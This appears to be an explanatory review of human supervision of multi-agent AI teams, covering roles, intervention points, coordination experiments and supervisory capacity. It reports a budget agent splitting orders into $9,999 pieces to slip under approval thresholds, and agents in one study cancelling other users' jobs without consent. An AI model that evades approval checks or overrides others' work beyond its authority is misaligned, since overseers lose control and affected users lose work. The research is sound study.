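# Human Supervisors in Teams of AI Agents: Effects on Coordination, Failures and Assessment

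## What is a hybrid human-agent team, and what do people do in it?

A hybrid human-agent team consists of one or more people and two or more AI agents that work on a shared or connected task. The people may direct the agents, advise them or do part of the work themselves. Software developers adopted such teams early. One developer can assign work to several coding agents and check the results. Researchers use several names for these teams, including human-AI teaming, human-agent collaboration and human-in-the-loop systems. Research on these teams draws on computer science and on human factors, the study of how people operate machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots.

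### Agents and how organisations combine them

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) running inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a database, observes the result, and starts again. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model. Developers can also make the harness pause for human approval. A program that sends every invoice through the same fixed series of prompts is a workflow, not an agent, because it cannot try something else when a step fails.

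Agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect one another's actions or knowledge. They can do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or a file that two agents both edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own record of the task. Ten agents in ten unconnected windows are not a multi-agent system under this definition, but a person who copies findings between the windows connects them.

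*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes three common ways to arrange a team of agents. In the first, an orchestrator divides a task among specialist agents and combines their results. The specialists rarely see the whole task, so a poor division harms all the work that follows. In the second, a group of equals shares one goal with nobody in charge, and each agent talks to all the others. This suits open-ended problems, such as diagnosing a fault from several angles. In the third, an organisation runs separate agents in a shared environment, such as one each for personnel, finance and IT support. Each agent has a lasting job and coordinates with the others only where their jobs affect each other.

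*AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) documents a study of stellar spectra in which researchers supervised an orchestrator and eight specialist roles, all running on xAI's Grok. When a concern called for a scientific or editorial decision, the orchestrator referred it to the researchers and passed their answer on to the specialists. The paper cautions that "specialist" refers to tasks and tools and does not imply different underlying models or independent judgement. When all nine roles agree, a supervisor may therefore be getting something closer to one opinion.

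Designs like this were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents. The exception was coding, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, agents were more likely to interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, so some organisations probably have a multi-agent system that nobody designed as one.

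### A purchasing department

For example, a pump manufacturer needs 400 valves. An orchestrator divides the job among three purchasing agents: one finds suppliers and collects quotes, one monitors stock and proposes quantities, and one schedules payments within the budget. A purchasing manager supervises all of them. An engineer answers questions about specifications, such as whether a cheaper valve can withstand the pressure.

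The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes a conflict between two agents in an invented retail scenario. The stock agent has to keep goods available, and the budget agent has to conserve cash. When the budget agent starts requiring approval for orders above a certain size, the orders begin to arrive in pieces of $9,999.

### Three human roles

A supervisor sets the agents' goals, watches their work and can approve, redirect or stop it. A domain expert supplies specialist knowledge or judgement that the agents lack. A working partner does part of the task alongside the agents. The purchasing manager is a supervisor, and the engineer is a domain expert. A buyer who phones a long-standing supplier while the agents work through the other quotations is a working partner.

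These roles describe what someone is doing at a given moment, and one person may hold several. The manager is a working partner while making that telephone call. In a small firm the manager may also be the engineer, so the same person vouches for the valve and approves the order.

Other authors classify people differently, and their terms do not always fit the roles described here. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes end-users without specialist knowledge, domain experts who oversee an AI system's training, and expert users who work with it after deployment. The pump engineer, whom the agents consult during a job, would not be a "domain expert" in that sense.

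People can also be classified by how involved they are. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no means of taking control directly. An approver's part is limited to approving, and an observer's to watching. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. For example, the same purchasing agent could be designed to ask before sending each email or to send a hundred without asking. The word "supervisor" covers much of this range, so saying that a team has one doesn't specify how much that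 person can do.

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes supervision from delegation. A person who delegates gives instructions at the start and leaves the agent to carry them out, while a person who supervises keeps watching and adjusts the work as it goes. A manager who sets a quarterly budget for the agents and doesn't look at it again until the quarter ends has delegated, even if the organisation calls this supervision.

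### People as tools

In a fourth arrangement the agent runs the job and calls on a person when it needs one. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built such a system by borrowing from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for describing software tools so that a language model can use them. A description of a database tells the model what the database can do and what to send it. Tang and colleagues wrote the same kind of description for a person, under three headings:

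- Capabilities: judgement, creativity and the ability to act in the physical world.
- Information: expertise, private facts and personal preferences.
- Authority: what the person must decide, and what the person may permit the agent to do.

The system breaks a task into smaller and smaller parts and, for each part, chooses between doing the work itself and calling on the person. For example, it might ask a traveller to choose between two valid routes within the trip budget, because only the traveller knows whether comfort is worth the extra money. People answer slowly, change their minds and sometimes refuse, so the framework also requires the system to state the goal at the start, ask focused questions, explain mistakes and confirm the outcome at the end.

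Thirty-two people tested the Human Tool system, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each did one 15-minute task with the system and a comparable task with an ordinary assistant that had the same model, GPT-4o, and the same tools. Travel plans met 86.7% of the requirements with Human Tool and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. Story outlines scored by a language model got 68.4 with Human Tool and 58.6 with the ordinary assistant, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool outlines. Participants reported less mental effort with Human Tool when outlining stories, but the difference was not statistically significant for planning trips.

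The result is encouraging, but it covers only part of the framework because each test involved one person and short, low-stakes work. The participants credited much of the improvement to step-by-step guidance, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of that guidance from that of calling on a person at the right moment. Some participants also felt "carried along" by the system.

This arrangement depends on who starts the exchange. The engineer in the purchasing department is a domain expert no matter who starts it, but works as a callable tool when the orchestrator decides whether and when to ask. Tang and colleagues insist that the word "tool" describes coordination and does not reduce anyone's authority. That is true only if people have some authority that does not depend on the agent's decision to consult them. If the orchestrator alone judges which orders need the manager's permission,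 the manager has authority only over the orders it sends.

### Where a person can act

A person can step in at six points between the first request and the finished job. At each later point, they generally see more but can change less.

| Point | What the purchasing manager sees | What the manager can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The need for 400 valves, and no agent's work yet | Quantity, budget, deadline, which suppliers the agents may contact |
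| Reviewing the plan | The orchestrator's proposed steps | Any step, before an agent has contacted anybody |
| Approving an action | One proposed action, such as an order for a stated sum | Whether that action goes ahead; the choices that led to it need rework |
| Monitoring and interrupting | Searches, messages and drafts as they appear | Everything the agents have not yet done |
| Answering a question | The question, with whatever background the orchestrator attaches | The answer, and the steps that depend on it |
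| Reviewing finished work | The result and a record of the agents' actions | The next order, and this one if the supplier will cancel it |

Setting the goal matters more with AI agents than it did with older machines. Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor first decides what should happen, then teaches the machine by turning that decision into commands. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects, then had them draw how they supervise. The separate teaching step had mostly disappeared from the start of the job, because the agent could act directly on a plan in ordinary language. An omission in the plan therefore directly affects the work. One developer said the agent fills such gaps with guesses that become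 visible only at the final review.

A user who reviews the plan can catch the omission before work starts. In *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the orchestrator first asks about anything unclear in the request. It then shows its plan as a list of plain sentences that the user can edit, and nothing starts until the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a program would have been more flexible, but harder for most people to read.

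Once work begins, the same system shows the agents' browser live. The user can pause the agents, take over the browser, and hand it back. Before a high-stakes action, the agents prompt the user for approval and wait until the user allows or refuses it.

Even when a screen shows everything the agents do, a person may not be watching it. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed drew "waiting" as a separate stage from monitoring. Some used the time to supervise agents on other tasks, and one watched YouTube. When the researchers sorted 1,114 remarks on supervision from 30 online discussions among developers, 366 were about reviewing finished work and only 73 were about monitoring. These figures count what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

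Agents can also ask the person questions. The orchestrator in *Magentic-UI* can hand the user a step of the plan, such as a test that keeps automated programs off a website. Mozannar and colleagues told it to do so only for clarification or help, and only after the other agents had failed. They arrived at that rule by informal trial, and they note that there is no clear signal for when to interrupt someone. The user sees the questions the orchestrator asks, but not the ones it settles by assumption.

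At the final review, the user of *Magentic-UI* receives an answer, any files, and a trace of the agents' actions, with a screenshot linked to each entry. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks in Magentic-UI at once, and some changed the plan only after the "final answer" had appeared. Such late changes are often harmless in software. The developers studied by Park and colleagues told the agent what to correct or fixed the work themselves, then reviewed it again, and some recorded the lesson in a file for the agent's next task. They could also test the code. A purchasing manager cannot run a similar test of whether a supplier will deliver, and an order already sent may bind the company.

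### Failure modes and risks

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. A risk also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Reid and colleagues take this distinction from standard risk management, where an organisation first asks what could happen, then estimates likelihood and impact, and only then decides which risks it will accept.

Splitting a large order into pieces of $9,999 is a failure mode. Its risk depends on how often it happens and how much the lost bulk discounts cost. The splitting is less likely to continue if a manager compares the month's orders side by side, but a manager who sees only orders above the review threshold will never notice it. The risk therefore differs between the two managers even though the mechanism is the same. People can also introduce failure modes, such as approving an order without reading it, that tests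 of the agents alone would not reveal.

### What the study of agents alone leaves open

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers interactions among AI agents in a single organisation. It identifies six failure modes, from errors that spread between agents to conflicting targets, and offers methods to test for them. The researchers acknowledge that real deployments will include people as supervisors, team members or decision points, and that these people can change the risks. They leave human-agent collaboration out of scope, but state that many of their techniques "remain applicable" to hybrid systems and call these systems a promising area for future work.

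The statement about the techniques is plausible, since agents still exchange messages and pass on errors when a manager is present. But it is only a remark on scope, with no explanation of which methods carry over. The August 2026 follow-up by Reid and colleagues adds a discussion of how the volume of agents' work can overwhelm human reviewers. It again leaves workplaces where people and agents delegate tasks to each other for future work.

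Experiments on human-AI teams do not fill the gap either. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers from before April 2025. In 34 of them, the team was one person and one AI, often playing a game or classifying images. Some studies had several people with one AI or one person with several AIs, but none had several of both, as the purchasing department does with its two people and four agents.

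## How does adding people change the way agents coordinate?

Adding a person to a team differs from adding another agent because people differ from agents in authority, pace and adaptability. In the purchasing department, the agents must follow the manager's instructions but can disregard one another's suggestions. The manager reads one message in the time the agents take to exchange dozens. The manager also learns from last month's orders, and may hold to a view that every agent disputes. Any of these differences could change how well the members' actions fit together. Most experiments vary only one of them, so their results are easier to interpret but describe teams much simpler than a manager with three agents.

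### People and agents as equals

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that mixed people and agents in different proportions. Hughes and Habli's earlier review included no teams of this kind.

Everyone in a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each partner wrote one sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned the human players more money, so they had an incentive to match their partner's description, whatever it was. Players knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images.

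Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all members' sentences in the last round. They also measured how far people and agents had each moved towards the other side's first descriptions.

| Agents | People | Agreement in the last round | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | No agents present |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | About 0.75, or 8.0% higher | Agents, though the difference was not statistically significant |
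| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534, or 23.1% lower | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | About 0.59, or 14.5% lower | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | People |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of descriptions. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. A language model rated how much the descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18. People in the group with 18 agents also reported agreeing less with the description their group settled on.

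Read from the bottom up, the table shows how agreement changes as people are added to a team of agents. It drops when people grow from a quarter of the group to half, drops further at two-thirds, and recovers once they are a large majority. The experiment had no group made up only of agents, so it doesn't show what the first few people change.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the agents were at the start and how little they changed. Copies of one model share the same training, and their first sentences resembled each other far more than people's did. During the first 20 rounds, people also shifted towards their partners' wording more than agents did. People settled later, while the agents' behaviour changed much less over the game. A person in the group with 8 agents therefore met the same geometric description in about a third of rounds and varied human descriptions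 in the rest. In the group with 18 agents, nearly four in five partners gave the geometric description, and the six people gradually adopted it.

Two further groups of 16 people and 8 agents tested this explanation by changing the agents' instructions. Influence was measured by dividing the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions by their contribution to the words. This ratio was 0.599 under the original instructions, so the agents had shaped the wording more than the ideas. When agents were told to imitate their partners, the ratio fell to 0.342 and agreement did not change significantly. Telling agents to keep their own wording gave them more control over the group's ideas, raising the ratio to 1.304, but lowered agreement by a further 9.6%.

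Replacing the model with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a larger effect, raising agreement from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. The paper's explanation is that the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent, so it influenced the people less and they converged with one another. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the agreement score averages all 276 pairs in the group of 24, and only 120 of those pairs join two people. For the average to reach 0.725, the weaker agents probably ended up close to the people as well. Either way, this group coordinated less well with the more capable agents.

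Judging by the participant numbers, each condition had only one group, which is a serious weakness. The statistical tests treat group members as separate observations, although they had influenced one another for 40 rounds. Another group of 21 people and 3 agents might not have beaten the all-human group. The fall in agreement with 8 agents has better support, because both groups with altered instructions also agreed poorly. All the agents came from one model family, and the proportions at which agreement falls and recovers may differ for other families.

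The experiment tested only adaptability. Everyone moved at the pace of the rounds, nobody had authority over anyone else, and there was no correct description to find. By contrast, a purchasing manager who notices that two agents use "urgent" differently can tell them it means delivery within five days.

### Agents that keep changing their answers

The agents in the tangram game were steadier than the people. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) found that people were steadier than agents in a number game called Group Binary Search (*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*).

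In each round of the game, a group of 2 to 17 players tries to match a hidden target. Every player submits a number without seeing anyone else's, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to the target. Players cannot communicate, but they all receive the same feedback, which is only "too high" or "too low" in some games and includes the size of the error in others. A game ends after 15 rounds if the group has not solved it. Maini and colleagues had groups of language models play ten games in a row, with the targets and group sizes that Roberts and Goldstone had used with people in a 2011 study.

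Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too high. If each subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low. If each subtracts 10, they succeed, but none can know the others will do the same. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error they had just learned of. Groups of language models corrected about 139%, so their totals tended to swing from one side of the target to the other.

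People also became more likely to keep their number as the group approached the target, while the models went on changing theirs. In groups of 10 or more with exact feedback, 19% of human players kept one number for an entire game, compared with 4% in groups of two or three. None of the language models did this in any condition. By keeping the same number, these people made the task easier for the other players, who had fewer changes to allow for.

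In groups of two or three, the models did better than people when the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". Single-model groups needed between 6.7 and 9.0 rounds on average, and people needed 9.3. People did better when the feedback included the size of the error, needing 4.3 rounds against 5.0 to 11.3 for the models. Knowing the size of the error helps a group only if its members can divide the correction among themselves.

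Human groups also improved with practice, needing 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game under directional feedback and 0.57 fewer under exact feedback. The models showed no reliable improvement, although they had access to the results of all earlier games, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse in one condition. Mixing different models in one group made the players' behaviour more varied but did not help them reach the target.

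These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Training can also change how readily a model switches numbers. Maini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it when it kept its number and gave a coherent reason. Its probability of keeping its number rose from near 0 to near 100%, and versions between these extremes often solved more games than those at either end.

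Like the tangram game, Group Binary Search tests adaptability among players who have equal roles and move at the same pace. It compares human groups with groups of models but includes no mixed teams, so its results can only suggest what a person would add. If one person playing with 16 agents kept their number fixed, one fewer number would change, but the 16 agents would still overcorrect.

Together, the two games suggest that agents aren't inherently inclined either to stick with a choice or to keep changing it. In the tangram game, the picture stayed on the screen, and the model could return to a description it had ready from training. In the other game, the number was hidden, so players had neither a picture nor a ready description to return to, and they learned from each round's feedback that something had to change.

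### When an odd move helps

A group does not always need steadiness. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied the reverse case, in which a few machines join a group of people.

The experiment involved 4,000 people and 230 games, each on a network of 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours in the network had the same colour. Players saw only their own neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck with two neighbours still clashing even though every player had the best colour available given their neighbours' choices. To get unstuck, someone had to choose a colour that looked worse.

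In most of the games, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people. The bots had no language model and usually chose whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours. Some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones, which gave nine combinations of randomness and position.

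Of the nine setups, only the one with bots in the best-connected positions making 10% of their choices at random differed significantly from the all-human games. Those groups solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone, and the median time fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. Well-connected bots that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes but prolonged the ones that no single sensible move could fix. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time made the whole network less stable.

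The 10% bots also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people became more willing to try odd colours, while people with few connections became less willing. People with no link to a bot also resolved clashes with each other sooner. The benefit was similar in a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots.

The experiment also tests adaptability, this time of people responding to machines. The bots had no authority, although a central position gave them more influence. They acted every 1.5 seconds to match typical human reaction time.

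The contrast with Group Binary Search arises because a group that keeps overshooting needs members who keep their choices fixed, while a group stuck in a dead end needs someone to disrupt it. A person could plausibly disrupt a stuck team of agents, for example by insisting on a supplier that every agent had ranked low. The colour game supports this only by analogy, since the people in that game were the ones who were stuck.

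### When to give a command

Supervisors choose when to step in while agents are working. Researchers have studied this choice closely in robot swarms. A swarm has no central controller and consists of many simple robots that follow local rules, such as moving in the average direction of their neighbours. An operator usually commands the swarm as a whole.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots in search of hidden targets. When the operator sent a new direction, each robot received it with a random error in angle. The robots corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with that of nearby robots. If another command arrived before they had finished, it introduced new errors and the averaging had to start again.

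Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. They contrast it with neglect tolerance, an older measure of how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers. Neglect tolerance is based on the assumption that attention is scarce but always helpful, so it leaves out the cases neglect benevolence describes, where attention does harm.

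Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, and Sycara (2016) sets out the definition in steps in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. The definition starts with a system that is already running, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, and one command that the operator wants to give. A state of the system is neglect benevolent if giving the command at once produces a worse result than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

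An example with a single robot shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot covers half the remaining distance to its goal each second. It is 16 metres from its goal when the operator picks a new one on the same path, 4 metres short of the old one. If the operator sends the command immediately, the robot has 12 metres to go, and because it slows down as it approaches, it is still almost 40 centimetres away after five seconds. If the operator waits two seconds, the old command brings the robot to within 8 metres of the old goal and then 4, which is where the new goal lies, and the new command only has to stop it there.

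Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change depends on the current state in fixed proportions, as it does for this robot. They also found a way to calculate the best time to give a command. In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later command brought all of them there. In another, the best time was 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds was too early.

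The results with human operators are more mixed. In one condition, Walker and colleagues delayed every signal between the operator and the swarm by 10 seconds in each direction. Operators gave 17.8 commands on average, compared with 27.8 without the delay, and the robots stayed better connected to each other, as the theory predicts. But the operators found 16.7 targets instead of 19.9. Working from outdated information about the robots' positions hurt the operators more than fewer interruptions helped the swarm. When the display also predicted the robots' future positions, operators found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay.

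So the benefit comes from well-timed input, and a slow connection does not improve the operator's timing. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays showing how close the robots are to agreement can help.

This research varies the operator's pace but keeps their authority the same. Unlike a busy supervisor's delays, the operator's waiting is also deliberate. The results may not apply to language models, because these agents do not average their directions and the proof does not cover them. A similar problem could still arise in the purchasing department. If the manager changes the delivery date while the stock and payment agents are exchanging figures based on the previous change, the team may be working from three dates at once. Waiting for the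 agents to finish would avoid this, but could do harm if one of them is about to send an order that the company cannot cancel. Swarm experiments measure time and targets found, and their mistakes are usually easier to reverse, since a robot that heads the wrong way for ten seconds can usually turn round.

### How much authority, and whose

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) varied how strongly an operator could influence a swarm. The simulated robots searched for the best of several sites the way honeybees choose a nest, with scouts reporting back and the swarm gradually committing to one site. The operator could place beacons on the map. A weak beacon attracted robots already exploring nearby. A strong beacon also drew robots out from the base and made them ignore sites elsewhere.

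In one test, the simulated operator had false information about the sites and kept pushing the swarm towards the wrong one. The operator could drive the swarm to any site, however poor, when the beacons were strong, but the swarm chose the best site more often when they were weak. In another test, the best site lay behind traps that the operator did not know about. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and no more than 21% with weak ones.

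These tests use an operator who is wrong and does not listen, so they favour weak influence. But without any operator, the swarm chose the best of 48 possible sites in only 39% of runs, so an operator with good information could have helped. The case for strong authority therefore depends on whether the person knows something the group does not, and whether the group can report that the person is mistaken.

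Authority can also be split among several people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals but shared a limited resource, which in the four settings was a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. No live people took part. A written request, sometimes spread over several calls, stood in for each user.

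The single agent generally did better for the group. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other. The figures were 92% and 81% for the release queue, and 84% and 70% for the clinic, where an urgent patient needed an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot needed a new one. On group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

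Paliskara and colleagues found that the problems differed by setting. On the computing budget, as teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement, several times per run. Opus 5 never did so. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, which suggests that the group needed somebody to set priorities, even though those agents had no right to do so.

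Letting agents message each other did not reliably prevent coordination failures. On the clinic's calendar, teams without messaging did as well as or better than teams with it for every model but one. Opus 5 reached 81% without messages and 70% with them, possibly because shared patient notes already contained much of the information. For group orders, the special request had almost always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message had entered its working record.

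Giving one member authority helped in some settings. On the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and could settle whose job came first. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team, and with an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 users outperformed the single agent. A lead helped little on group orders, because a lead with unread messages makes the same mistake as any other agent. Allowing only a lead to check out rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them rescued 45%. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%.

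The comparison favours the single agent in one respect, because most of the scores measure value to the group. A researcher whose job the single agent drops to benefit the group might well prefer a personal representative. The study tests how to divide authority but does not account for human pace and adaptability. Real users might phone each other, withdraw a request or lose patience.

A person with authority may not have to direct the agents throughout the work. In the release queue, a team with a lead reached 97% of the best result when all its agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead ruled out the last item. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. A human manager could do the equivalent by ranking the jobs before work begins. A manager who acted as the lead during the work would have to keep up with messages from as many as 16 agents.

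## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long the agents can work alone, how much attention each one then needs, and whether their requests arrive separately or together. In mid-2026, most people ran one agent at a time, experienced developers often ran about three, and employees of the companies that build agents ran more.

### How many agents people run

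Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other computer work. They counted agents as simultaneous if the agents worked for the same person in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. For each user, they took the highest number of simultaneous agents in the week before 11 June 2026.

Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% had run five or more agents at once, and only 10.7% had never run two at once. Outside the company, 63.9% of people with personal accounts and 67.4% of those with organisational accounts had never run two at once, and most of the others had run at most two. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool and many colleagues to learn from, so Johnston and colleagues present them as an example of how people may use agents in the future rather than as typical users.

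A weekly peak is also a poor measure of the usual load, because someone who ran five agents for one minute counts the same as someone who did so every day. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, so some of that work must have happened while nobody was watching.

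Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly ran several coding agents for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of them usually ran three at once. Participants' maximums were generally between three and eight, though one described handing small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. They mostly started extra agents to fill the time spent waiting for the first one. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which were also the events that needed the quickest response. Sometimes they returned to an agent to find it had been stuck for a while.

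### Attention as the bottleneck

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck on what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

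*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that reading a week of agents' output at 250 words per minute would take one person 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so people in engineering and research cannot be reading most of that output.

Employees spent about 22% of their work managing agents, up from 10%, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. This work includes writing specifications for groups of agents, reviewing their performance, and building an agent to sort the requests that other agents make. Sorting is necessary because the agents are poor at signalling urgency. One engineer complained that they raise trivial requests with as much alarm as serious ones.

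Accounts of the study disagree about how long agents wait. PyTorchKR reports that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of session delays came from waiting for a person, which could be much less time. Hochstein writes that agents spend longer waiting than working, which fits PyTorchKR's account better.

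These figures describe one unusual company, which sells these agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism in the Guardian of the study's motives and framing. The newspaper reported at the time that Anthropic might go public as early as November. The 22% is also an estimate from an analysis of chat summaries, not a timed measurement.

### The fan-out formula

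Long before language-model agents existed, robotics researchers had a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) and developed it with Jacob Crandall and Curtis Nielsen in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). The formula uses neglect time (or neglect tolerance), which is how long a robot can work unattended, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again.

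fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent in the purchasing department handles a separate order, and each runs for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the manager's time. The formula gives 25 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent works for 25 minutes, the manager can spend 5 minutes on each of the other five, and then the first one needs the manager again.

This works only if the agents take turns perfectly. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of people who supervise several unmanned aircraft:

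fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to reorient, or has not noticed that it needs help. In one simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Failure to notice caused the most waiting. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed also had trouble noticing when agents were stuck.

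### What waiting does to the purchasing department

A standard model from queueing theory shows how much waiting to expect. Factory planners use it to decide how many machines one mechanic can look after. Each agent works for an average of 25 minutes, then stops and needs an average of 5 minutes of the manager's time before it can continue. Both times vary randomly and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than average and a few are much longer.

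| Agents | Average time from stopping to restarting | Work done, in full-time agents | Share of time the manager is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 minutes | 1.6 | 32% |
| 4 | 8.2 minutes | 3.0 | 60% |
| 6 | 12.1 minutes | 4.0 | 81% |
| 10 | 25.9 minutes | 4.9 | 98% |

One manager can keep at most five agents working full time. A manager working without breaks can handle 12 requests an hour, and each response lets an agent work for an average of 25 minutes, which makes 300 minutes of agent work per hour. Adding agents doesn't raise this limit, because it only lengthens the queue of requests.

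Below the ceiling, the calculation requires the share of time the manager is idle. With four agents and none stopped, new requests arrive at a rate of 4/25 per minute, because each working agent stops on average once every 25 minutes. The manager clears requests at a rate of 1/5 per minute. Over a long period, the department must move from "none stopped" to "one stopped" as often as it moves back, so it spends 4/25 ÷ 1/5 = 0.8 times as long with one agent stopped as with none.

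The same reasoning gives the later steps, with one fewer agent still running each time. Having two agents stopped is 0.6 times as common as having one, three is 0.4 times as common as two, and four is 0.2 times as common as three. If having none stopped is given a weight of 1, the five situations have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.192 and 0.038, which add up to 2.51. The manager is therefore idle for 1 ÷ 2.51, or 40%, of the time and busy for the other 60%.

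A manager who is busy 60% of the time handles about 7.2 requests an hour. Agents work for 25 minutes per request, so together they do 180 minutes of work an hour, as much as three agents working full time. Each of the four agents has a cycle of 33.2 minutes: 25 working, 3.2 waiting in the queue and 5 with the manager.

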